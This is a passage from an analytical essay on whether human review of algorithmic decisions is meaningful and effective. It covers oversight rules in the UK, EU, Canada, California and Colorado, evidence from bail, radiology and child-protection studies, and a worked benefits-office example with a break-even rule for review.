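Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined the quality of human involvement in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026). According to Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, the committee concluded that merely having a human in the loop is not enough. It wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that was not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power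 to act on that view in the time available. The committee called for a risk-based AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent statutory oversight body. Its recommendations to the government are not binding.

### When an official signs the decision

When a British official is meaningfully involved in a decision, it falls outside Articles 22A to 22D, but older public law still applies. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the House of Lords reviewed an education minister's intervention in a local council's plans for its schools. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. Public lawyers call the obligation to take such steps the *Tameside* duty to inquire.

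The argument for extending the duty to algorithms is that it belongs to whoever makes the decision, wherever the advice came from. An official who signs on a system's recommendation must therefore still take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know. In the benefits office, that might mean checking whether the file contains a payslip that contradicts the recommendation. It might also mean knowing how often the system wrongly recommends stopping a payment, which in the example is 10 times in 100. An official who knows neither has arguably not met the duty, even if they sincerely agreed with the recommendation.

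The argument is sound in principle but is of limited help to claimants. Courts generally let the decision-maker choose how far to inquire and intervene only if that choice was irrational. An office could say that it tested the system before launch and reasonably relied on the results. The claimant also has to bring the case, usually without knowing what the official looked at.

More demanding courts might follow the Court of Appeal's approach in *Bridges* (2020), a related case about South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The court held that the force had breached its separate statutory equality duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Officers checked each match before acting, but the court did not accept this as a substitute, partly because people make mistakes too. By the same reasoning, a benefits office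 could not answer questions about bias in its system by pointing to its ten reviewers.

### Requiring effective oversight

The EU's AI Act bases its requirements on a system's risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, judging creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override the output or decline to use it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

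Neither article generally requires anyone to approve individual decisions. Baum and Laux therefore argue that Article 14 demands a structurally different role from the one people find in Article 22 of the GDPR. The difference matters to designers because an arrangement can satisfy one law and breach the other. Giving enough staff a set period to veto decisions might count as effective oversight under the AI Act, but any decision that took effect without anyone opening it could still be solely automated under the GDPR. Requiring an official to approve every case may satisfy a formal reading of the GDPR and still leave that official with no way to notice that the whole system has gone wrong.

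Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, has a stricter rule. No deployer may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive the two-person rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. These are the fields where such systems are most likely to be used.

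These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are largely exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has said who the overseer is. She says companies often give the job to people who already worked for them, including senior staff they let go and then rehired as contractors.

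Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the required level of human involvement on a decision's impact. Before a federal department launches a system, it must complete a questionnaire and publish the results. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four impact levels. At levels I and II, where effects are minor or likely to be reversible, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision.

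Grading directs scarce reviewers to the decisions that matter most, but it also gives departments a reason to dispute the classification. Level III begins above 50 per cent of the maximum impact score, and a department that reports enough safeguards can deduct 15 per cent from its score. A system that starts at 55 per cent can therefore drop to level II, where human involvement is not mandatory. The level also applies to the whole system rather than to each type of decision. The benefits office's system both renews and stops payments, so a single level could be too strict for renewals or too lax for stops. An office might also describe a stopped payment as reversible because the claimant can get the money back later, although repayment would not undo an eviction in the meantime.

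California's SB 947 is more specific about what the human does with an individual case. It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. As SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) explains, an employer that relies *primarily* on one must have a reviewer corroborate the output with information such as personnel records, work product or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. Workers learn about the system only afterwards and cannot sue under the law. Penalties run to $500 per violation.

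SB 947 improves on a bare power to override because somebody must find support for the system's output before the employer acts on it. SmarterArticles describes a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated warnings and terminations for low productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied to press coverage that supervisors could override the process. Under SB 947, that answer would not be enough. But the supporting information may come from the same source as the output. If a scanner wrongly records a warehouse worker as idle and the personnel file repeats the scanner's figures, the reviewer will find support in the file even though it contains no new evidence.

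### Putting the burden on the institution

Organisations subject to the GDPR must already be able to demonstrate compliance. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* goes further by specifying what an institution must disprove, which is that an algorithm's output "materially influences" a decision. An output does so if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The Act covers decisions in fields such as employment, lending, housing and public benefits, including renewals. It defines a deployer as a person doing business in Colorado, so it more clearly covers a contractor that runs benefit renewals than the state agency that hired it.

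On 19 November 2026 the state's Attorney General adopted rules under which a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision-making process. Staney (2026) quotes this central provision in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. Evidence that the deployer has made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts.

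In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but evidence of the rest of the manager's review can probably rebut it. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. In the benefits office, reviewers see the recommendation on every file, so the presumption would cover all 1,000 cases. The office would have to show that 3.6 minutes was reasonably enough time to analyse the rest of the file, which would be easier for a simple income check than for a disputed absence from an interview.

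A deployer that cannot rebut the presumption has duties to the people it turns down. It must send an explanation within 30 days of the decision and answer requests for more information within 15 days. If someone asks for human review, it must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days, without help from AI. Under the Act's definition of *meaningful human review*, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained, consider the available primary evidence, avoid defaulting to the system's output, and have enough information to understand the output's limits and the main factors behind it.

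Suppose one in ten of the 100 claimants whose payments stop each day asks for review. At 36 minutes each, those reviews would fill one reviewer's working day. The office might try to reduce this load by arguing that it need only provide review "to the extent commercially reasonable", but that phrase is hard to apply to an office that does not engage in commerce.

The presumption determines only whether the Act's duties apply, not whether a decision was wrong or discriminatory. If the office rebuts it by showing that the first review was thorough, the claimant loses the Act's right to a second review. This result is odd, but it is reasonable if the office presents its evidence honestly.

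Enforcement is uncertain for now. Staney reports that the rules are adopted but not yet final, and that a court order in a challenge by the AI developer xAI suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge decides. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, normally after giving the deployer 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that a promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the duties take effect.

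### The cheapest way to comply

A restriction on solely automated decisions gives an office that wants to spend as little as possible a reason to hire someone to approve the system's recommendations without reviewing them. At ten seconds per case, one official could approve all 1,000 recommendations in under three hours. SmarterArticles cites a 2019 warning by the researcher Ben Wagner that rules for purely automated decisions do not apply when people rubber-stamp the results. *SCHUFA* and the tests of meaningful involvement narrow this loophole, but a regulator still has to investigate whether the official's review was real. Until that happens, an office that admits its system makes the decisions has more legal duties than one that conceals it.

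A duty of effective oversight encourages an office to install a stop button, train staff on automation bias and name a supervisor with authority to intervene. These measures are useful, but none of them requires anyone to correct a decision, and people who are fully aware of automation bias can still have it. In a survey of oversight policies, Green raises the more basic concern that people often cannot do what the policies require of them. Providers also have a reason to describe their products as merely preparatory, because the AI Act exempts some preparatory systems, though not those that profile people.

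When an office bears the burden of proof, paperwork is the easiest evidence to produce. The office could add a compulsory notes field, which reviewers would fill with the same sentence each time, or keep each file open on screen long enough to suggest a careful review. Colorado's treatment of inconsistent decisions as evidence could also tempt reviewers to overturn recommendations at random to show their independence. If they overturned 50 of the 1,000 daily recommendations this way, their override record would look excellent, but they would on average fix only two or three wrong recommendations and reverse 47 or 48 correct ones. Daily errors would rise from 50 to about 95.

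Disclosure to claimants does not necessarily reveal how long a human review takes. An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required deployers to describe the role of any human reviewer. One of its examples was a notice stating that an employee reviews a score along with the system's inputs, which would be true whether the review took ten seconds or 36 minutes.

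The office could also redesign the tool to avoid the presumption. Colorado's Act excludes systems that only summarise or organise information for human review without producing a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. Replacing "stop payment" with a neutral summary might help reviewers think for themselves. But a summary that opens with a missed appointment and leaves out the doctor's note would still push them towards stopping payment, and would be harder to identify as a recommendation.

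Even so, the burden of proof is probably the most promising of the three techniques against nominal review, which happens only on paper, without anyone examining the case. Records of time, evidence and reasons at least give an investigator something to compare with the files, while a signature proves almost nothing. This advantage depends on someone investigating, and for the fiscal year in which the Act takes effect, the Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement it, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

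## Whether human review makes algorithmic decisions better

To rebut Colorado's presumption, an institution has to show that its reviewers had time, authority and expertise, but not that they made fewer mistakes than the system would have made alone. An office that employs reviewers to correct errors needs to know whether they reduce mistakes, and the research on this is less reassuring than the drafters of most of these laws assumed.

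Green reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidance papers, court rulings and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and found that they rarely cite evidence that people can carry out that oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

Green concludes from the research that people mostly cannot improve algorithmic decisions by reviewing them. They reject accurate recommendations and accept inaccurate ones. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they really were. Training reduces automation bias without removing it, and explaining a recommendation can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

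He also makes an argument that doesn't depend on experiments. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. If the algorithm is so poor that staff must often overrule it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. This argument is strong when staff are checking predictions but weaker when the system is missing facts, because a clerk who predicts worse than the system can still notice a payslip that nobody entered into it.

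Before an agency adopts a system, Green would require it to publish a written case that the decision suits an algorithm and that the algorithm is trustworthy. The more a decision depends on individual discretion, the weaker the case for automating it. Green would assume that human oversight does not work until the agency proves otherwise. An agency that plans to rely on human overseers would therefore have to show by experiment that they can do the job, testing lay people first and then practitioners, and keep monitoring them afterwards. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

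That default is open to challenge. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most empirical work on oversight consists of controlled studies in which people check outputs in artificial tasks. Failure in these tasks gives some reason to doubt real reviewers, but it doesn't show that they fail. Success can also mean different things. Gaube and colleagues describe three standards, from easiest to hardest: people take over when the system fails, they catch its errors, or people and system together do better than either alone. Reviewers who never meet the last standard might still prevent a good deal of harm.

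### Three comparisons

In this invented example, the benefits office's ten reviewers would get 80 of the 1,000 daily cases wrong without the system, and the system alone gets 50 wrong. Together, they get 39 wrong in the better version and about 67 in the worse one.

| Reviewers with the system, compared with | Better version (39 errors) | Worse version (about 67 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone (80 errors) | 41 fewer | 13 fewer |
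| The system alone (50 errors) | 11 fewer | 17 more |
| The better of the two (here the system, 50 errors) | 11 fewer | 17 more |

The supplier could truthfully advertise that even the worse version cuts errors by 16 per cent, because staff make fewer errors with the system than without it. That comparison helps an office decide whether to buy the system. An office that already has the system and is deciding whether to keep paying reviewers should compare the combination of staff and system with the system alone. Comparing the combination with the better of staff alone and the system alone shows whether combining them is worthwhile, since an office concerned only with errors could use the better one by itself.

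Studies often report only one comparison and leave readers to assume the result of another. In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen (2019), people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted reoffending more accurately than people who did not, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. Supporters of decision aids and critics of human review could therefore both correctly cite the experiment. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, treats the two findings separately.

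### What the pooled experiments found

The broadest evidence comes from two meta-analyses by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) pooled experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026) did the same for generative AI, which includes language models, using an almost entirely new set of studies. Both measure differences in Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores and corrects for small samples. By convention, a value around 0.5 is a medium-sized effect.

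| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Humans with AI, against humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Humans with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people perform better with AI than without it, but the combination does worse than whichever of the two is better alone. The 2026 results do not suggest that this penalty is disappearing. That had seemed possible because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023.

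The average effect varies with whether people or the AI are better at the task, though. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 data, combining the two produced a gain of 0.46 where people were better and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. A benefits office makes decisions, and it probably bought its system because the system made them better than the staff did. It should therefore expect human review to make its decisions worse unless its reviewers can contribute something the system lacks.

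The 2026 analysis has several weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also measured the AI alone, so more than nine tenths of the evidence can't help an institution decide whether to keep its reviewers. The benchmark is also slightly too hard to beat, because it takes the better of two noisy results. Results varied very widely between experiments. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the systems tested are probably well behind those in use in December 2026. If newer systems are better at making decisions, the 2024 split suggests that reviewers will find it harder to improve on them.

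Vaccaro and colleagues also found that human-AI combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. People gained more over working alone when the AI provided explanations. This is compatible with Green, because explanations can help people use good advice and also make them trust bad advice more. These patterns are correlations between studies that differ in many other ways. One still raises a problem for Green's proposal to start with cheap tests on lay people recruited online. Such crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so an agency that began with them might reject an arrangement that would have worked with its own staff.

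### Judges who overrule a risk score

Some of the best evidence on real overrides comes from courts. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The 62 judges in the sample were free to disagree, and across 37,855 cases they overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations (12 per cent of those to release and 54 per cent of those to detain).

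To evaluate those overrides, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who detains more people will see less misconduct however poor their judgement. They also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so different judges received similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers extended the trend across judges to the point where a judge would release everyone below that score, and so estimated the misconduct rate for the whole group, including those whom stricter judges had detained.

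On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, compared with following the algorithm's ranking of defendants. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues, for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They also had similar experience and political affiliations, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances when setting money bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The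 weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. They became more likely to detain low-risk people after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

The researchers then built a model that imitated the judges' decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The stronger judges did better than this model, but the weaker judges did worse, so whatever else the weaker judges took into account was making their decisions less accurate.

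Someone choosing reviewers could not have identified the good judges by counting their overrides. Outcome data would not have identified them reliably either, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. The researchers could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but most of their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show which ones did.

The setting may also have made the judges' decisions worse. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and involved no questions to the defendant. That is close to the benefits office's 3.6 minutes per case, but the results are weaker evidence about judges who have time to investigate. The law also gave the judges a single aim, preventing misconduct while releasing most people, so the results do not apply directly to sentencing, where judges may weigh several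 aims.

A recommendation can also influence a judge's decision independently of the information it is based on. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on a tool's advice may expect less blame if the person reoffends. Reviewers who follow a system for that reason may be able to spot its mistakes but still have good reason not to correct them.

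### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether the court saw a risk assessment at a defendant's first hearing. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, came with a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person on a signature. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

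Their method gets around missing outcomes. A judge can err by releasing someone who then offends, which appears in the records, or by requiring cash from someone who would have behaved well anyway, which nobody can observe. But random assignment gives both groups of cases about the same share of people who would behave well if released. If judges who see the recommendation release more of those people, they must be requiring cash unnecessarily from correspondingly fewer. The researchers could therefore measure the difference in error rates between the two groups without knowing either rate.

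They found no significant difference. Judges who saw the tool's recommendation agreed with it in about 76 per cent of cases, but judges who did not see it made the same decision as the tool in 70 per cent, so the high agreement is little evidence that judges depended on the recommendation.

No group of cases went to the tool alone, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits for how it would have performed. Even within those limits, the tool would clearly have required cash unnecessarily more often than the judges did. The researchers ran the same comparison for Llama 3, a language model given only the tool's inputs. It was also harsher than the judges and made more mistakes overall. Llama 3 is now an old model, and this result is a poor guide to what a current one would do with a full case file.

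*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, confirms that showing the court the tool's assessment changed decisions without significantly changing outcomes. Among people with the second-highest score for new criminal activity, the share released on a signature fell from 58 to 45 per cent. Across all cases, 28 per cent of people were linked to new criminal activity when the court saw the assessment and 27 per cent when it did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

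Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of those arrested would behave differently depending on the bail decision, so even perfect advice could have changed little. A benefits office doesn't have this second problem, because stopping a payment always has an effect.

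The Dane County judges did better than their tool, while most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than theirs. Both findings can be right. The city in Angelova's study had developed and repeatedly updated its tool on local defendants, whereas the Dane County tool seems to have predicted poorly there. The studies also measured errors differently. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and algorithm at equal release rates, so a harsh threshold did not count against the algorithm. The Dane County study counted every unnecessary demand for cash bail as an error, and the tool recommended cash bail often. Keeping a person in charge therefore protected some defendants from a badly set threshold, although adjusting the threshold might have done so more easily.

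Other court studies are inconclusive. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most a modest effect on real decisions, and they find little sign that judges rely on them too much. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending after courts adopted such tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Nearly all this research concerns simple statistical scores, some of them little more than a weighted checklist, and its findings about accuracy apply only to those tools. Its findings about how people misuse extra information are more likely to apply to newer tools, because they concern judges' behaviour.

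### Radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied the information professional radiologists saw when they assessed a case. The radiologists' performance improved on average when they saw contextual information that the AI did not have, but not when they saw the AI's predictions.

The researchers attribute the disappointing result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own impressions. If the same shadow on a scan misleads both the radiologist and the software, their agreement is weak evidence, and a radiologist who treats it as independent confirmation will become too confident.

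The EDPS guide's example of radiologists whose accuracy fell when an AI system made wrong suggestions seems to show too much trust rather than too little. Both problems can occur together, because someone can give good advice too little weight on average and still follow bad advice when it comes. Simply telling reviewers to trust the system less, or more, would reduce one mistake but worsen the other.

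Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, cases are best assigned either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. This counts against the most familiar form of review, in which the reviewer sees a recommendation for every case. People could still decide the cases they handle best, if those cases can be identified in advance.

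### Call screeners and fraud accusations

The most encouraging results come from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about possible abuse or neglect see a score that predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Green himself cites this as evidence that staff could override many of the algorithm's errors.

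The screeners knew what the caller had alleged, so they could notice when a score did not fit. A faulty score of this kind is probably easier to catch than a plausible but mistaken prediction, because it may conflict with obvious facts. The study is therefore good evidence that people can catch malfunctions, but weaker evidence that they can improve a system that is working as designed.

*The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (2022), by Grimon and Mills, reports a randomised trial of a similar tool that varied whether child-protection workers saw a risk score. With the score available, fewer children went to hospital with injuries, and racial disparities in contact with the agency narrowed. Unlike most of the court research, the trial found that a decision aid improved the outcome people care about. This is a strong argument for giving good staff a good tool, but because the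 trial compared workers with and without the tool, it does not directly show how much the staff added to the tool.

The audit of MIDAS, Michigan's unemployment fraud system, found that 93 per cent of the automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those reviewed by people. This difference does not necessarily mean that human review cut the error rate by half.

The figures do not support that conclusion, because nobody assigned the cases at random and the ones that people reviewed may have been stronger from the start. If reviewers had received cases just like the automated ones, 93 of every 100 accusations would have been false. To bring the false share down to 44 per cent while keeping all 7 true accusations, they would have had to reject 87 or 88 of the 93 false ones, or about 94 per cent. If they had also mistakenly rejected some true accusations, they would have had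 to catch an even higher share of the false ones. Reviewers that accurate would be extraordinary, so the two sets of cases probably differed.

Even on the generous reading, more than four in ten of the people accused after human review had done nothing to justify the accusation. Human review cannot fix a process in which 93 of every 100 initial accusations are false. An agency that finds such a rate before launch should abandon the system instead of hiring people to check it. The Michigan case is therefore good evidence against fully automating a bad system and for Green's view that review can make a bad system look acceptable.

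### Whether overseers correct discrimination

Lawmakers often expect human overseers to protect people against biased algorithms. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment testing this with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices showed less gender bias, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, participants described putting their company's interests ahead of fairness.

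The system's fairness therefore mattered more than whether someone oversaw it. In American courts, judges sometimes add bias of their own. Green cites studies in which judges made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac found a similar pattern in Virginia, where judges who departed from a sentencing tool's advice tended to give Black offenders longer sentences. In child welfare, by contrast, some research suggests that caseworkers' overrides reduce racial disparities. An institution therefore cannot assume that overseers will correct a system's bias, although they evidently can.

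Bias is hard for reviewers to detect partly because each one sees few of the system's mistakes. The benefits office's system wrongly recommends stopping 10 payments a day, so each of the ten reviewers sees about one such case a day, or 20 in a month of 20 working days. Suppose claimants belong to two groups of equal size, and 12 of a reviewer's 20 cases come from one group and 8 from the other. Even a reviewer who recognised every mistake could reasonably attribute that split to chance. Across the whole office, the same proportions would give 120 cases against 80, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. An analyst could therefore detect the bias from one month of the office's combined records.

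### When reviewers help

Reviewers are most likely to help when they have relevant information that the system lacks. The successful bail judges made good use of facts that the algorithm did not use, contextual information helped the radiologists, and Allegheny's screeners had heard the allegation. If reviewers in the benefits office see only the data that the system has processed, they can offer little except a less consistent second opinion. They have a real chance of correcting the system if they can telephone the claimant or open a payslip that it could not read.

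Extra information helps only if reviewers use it well. The weaker bail judges had the same reports as the stronger ones, but used them badly and became less accurate. An institution that gives its reviewers more to read should also find out which facts predict errors and tell the reviewers what they are. In the benefits office, reviewers should probably act on a recent payslip that contradicts the recorded income, but not on a claimant's untidy handwriting.

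People also need to learn when they are wrong. In an experiment by Dressel and Farid (2018), lay people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this result an artefact. They think participants did so well because they learned immediately after each prediction whether it was correct, which judges do not. In later experiments without immediate feedback, people did considerably worse. A designer could take this as a suggestion to give reviewers feedback, although these participants were making their own predictions, and feedback might help less when people check an algorithm's.

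In real work, reviewers get feedback slowly and unevenly. A judge may learn that a released defendant committed a crime, but never that a detained defendant would not have. At the benefits office, some people whose payments are wrongly stopped will appeal, and their reviewers may eventually learn of the mistake, but people whose payments wrongly continue have no reason to complain. Reviewers who learn only from appeals will become more careful about stopping payments but no better at recognising claims that should have ended, unless the office checks a sample of renewals and tells them what it finds.

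## Choosing how to divide decisions between people and the system

Reviewers can improve on a system's decisions when they have useful information and time to use it, but few institutions can give every case that much time. The benefits office has spread its 3,600 minutes of staff time evenly over 1,000 files, but it could divide that time differently. A *configuration* specifies which cases the algorithm decides, which a person decides, and in what order they act. Changing the configuration can remove errors without adding reviewers.

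### Eight configurations

| Configuration | How it works | Best reason to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | A person decides without any output from the system | The decision depends on facts or judgements that the data do not contain | Slow, and inconsistent between officials |
| Algorithm as adviser | A person decides and may consult the output | The person can combine the output with other knowledge | People often give advice the wrong weight |
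| Mandatory approval | Nothing takes effect until a person signs | Mistakes would be hard to undo | Cases pile up, and signing can become a habit |
| Veto window | The system's decision takes effect unless a person stops it in time | Delay would itself do harm | Decisions that nobody opened also take effect |
| Routing by confidence | The system decides cases with high confidence scores, and people decide the rest | Staff time goes where errors are most common | Errors with high confidence scores go through |
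| Independent double judgment | A person and the system decide separately, and someone settles disagreements | Agreement between them is real evidence | Every case needs a full human decision |
| Automatic decision with sampled audit | The system decides, and people check a sample afterwards | Stakes are low and volume is high | Most individual errors stand |
| Automatic decision with human appeal | The system decides, and a person reconsiders if someone objects | The person affected knows something the system does not | People who do not object get no help |

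An official who uses the system as an adviser can read the file and reach a view before opening the score, while an official who must approve the system's recommendations starts from its answer. The two arrangements can look identical on an organisation chart, because in both a person has to act before anything happens.

A person can form a judgement alongside a system or through it, as a surgeon does when viewing a patient's organs through a digital overlay. Baum and Laux treat this distinction as separate from whether the person is in or on the loop. Neither way of forming a judgement is wrong in itself, but a judgement formed through the system is a poor check on it.

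Independent double judgment protects that check. On the office's illustrative figures, staff working alone get 80 cases wrong and the system gets 50 wrong. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only 4 cases, and they would disagree in 122. A senior official who settled 80 per cent of the disagreements correctly would leave about 28 errors. But if 25 of the system's errors came from bad records that also misled the staff, both would agree on the wrong answer in those cases, and the total would be about 41. The method helps most when staff and the system work from different evidence. It also takes more staff time than the office has, because someone must settle the disagreements after a full day of reviewing.

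Appeals make unusually good use of staff because claimants identify possible errors themselves. If ten claimants appeal each day and five are right, one reviewer can hear all ten appeals and restore five wrongly stopped payments. But the other five claimants whose payments were wrongly stopped don't appeal and get nothing, and appeals never catch payments that wrongly continue.

Chiodo and colleagues would add what they call "involved interaction", because each exchange with the machine gives the person another chance to notice a problem. They concede that this process is less predictable and becomes harder to explain the more it depends on repeated human input. Their argument is based on what such arrangements could compute in principle, so an office would still need to test whether its own staff use the extra chances well.

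### The break-even rule

For any configuration in which people review recommendations, a short calculation shows whether the review reduces errors. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-override rate. Assume a yes-or-no decision, so that overturning a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer. Out of *N* cases, reviewers correct *Npc* errors and create *N*(1 − *p*)*f* new ones. The number of wrong decisions after review is therefore

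*N* × [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

Without review it is *Np*. Review lowers errors only if *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*, which rearranges to

*c* / *f* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

The right-hand side is the number of correct recommendations for every wrong one. If there are nineteen, reviewers help only if they are more than nineteen times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one. Reviewers who overturn recommendations at random have a ratio of 1, so they help only if more than half the recommendations are wrong.

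| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Ratio of catch rate to false-override rate needed | Highest tolerable false-override rate if reviewers catch 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 99 | 0.4 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 19 | 2.1 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 9 | 4.4 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 4 | 10 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 1 | 40 per cent |

In the better version of the benefits office, reviewers catch 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and falsely override 2 per cent of correct ones, a ratio of 30, which is well above the threshold of 19. More ordinary reviewers might catch 40 per cent with the same rate of false overrides, a ratio of 20. They would correct 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations but overturn 19 of the 950 correct ones, so a full day's work by ten people would reduce the number of errors from 50 to 49.

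Now suppose the supplier improves the system until only 1 per cent of its recommendations are wrong. The same reviewers correct 4 of the 10 errors but overturn about 20 of the 990 correct recommendations, so errors rise from 10 to about 26. The result could be worse, because people tend to pay less attention when errors are rare. If an office upgrades its software but keeps the same review process, a review that used to reduce mistakes modestly may therefore become the largest source of them.

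### Unequal errors and the cost of review

The rule so far treats all errors as equally bad. To drop that assumption, let *A* be the harm done when a wrong recommendation stands, *B* the harm done when a reviewer overturns a correct one, and *r* the cost of reviewing a case, all in the same units. Review is worthwhile if

*pcA* − (1 − *p*)*fB* > *r*.

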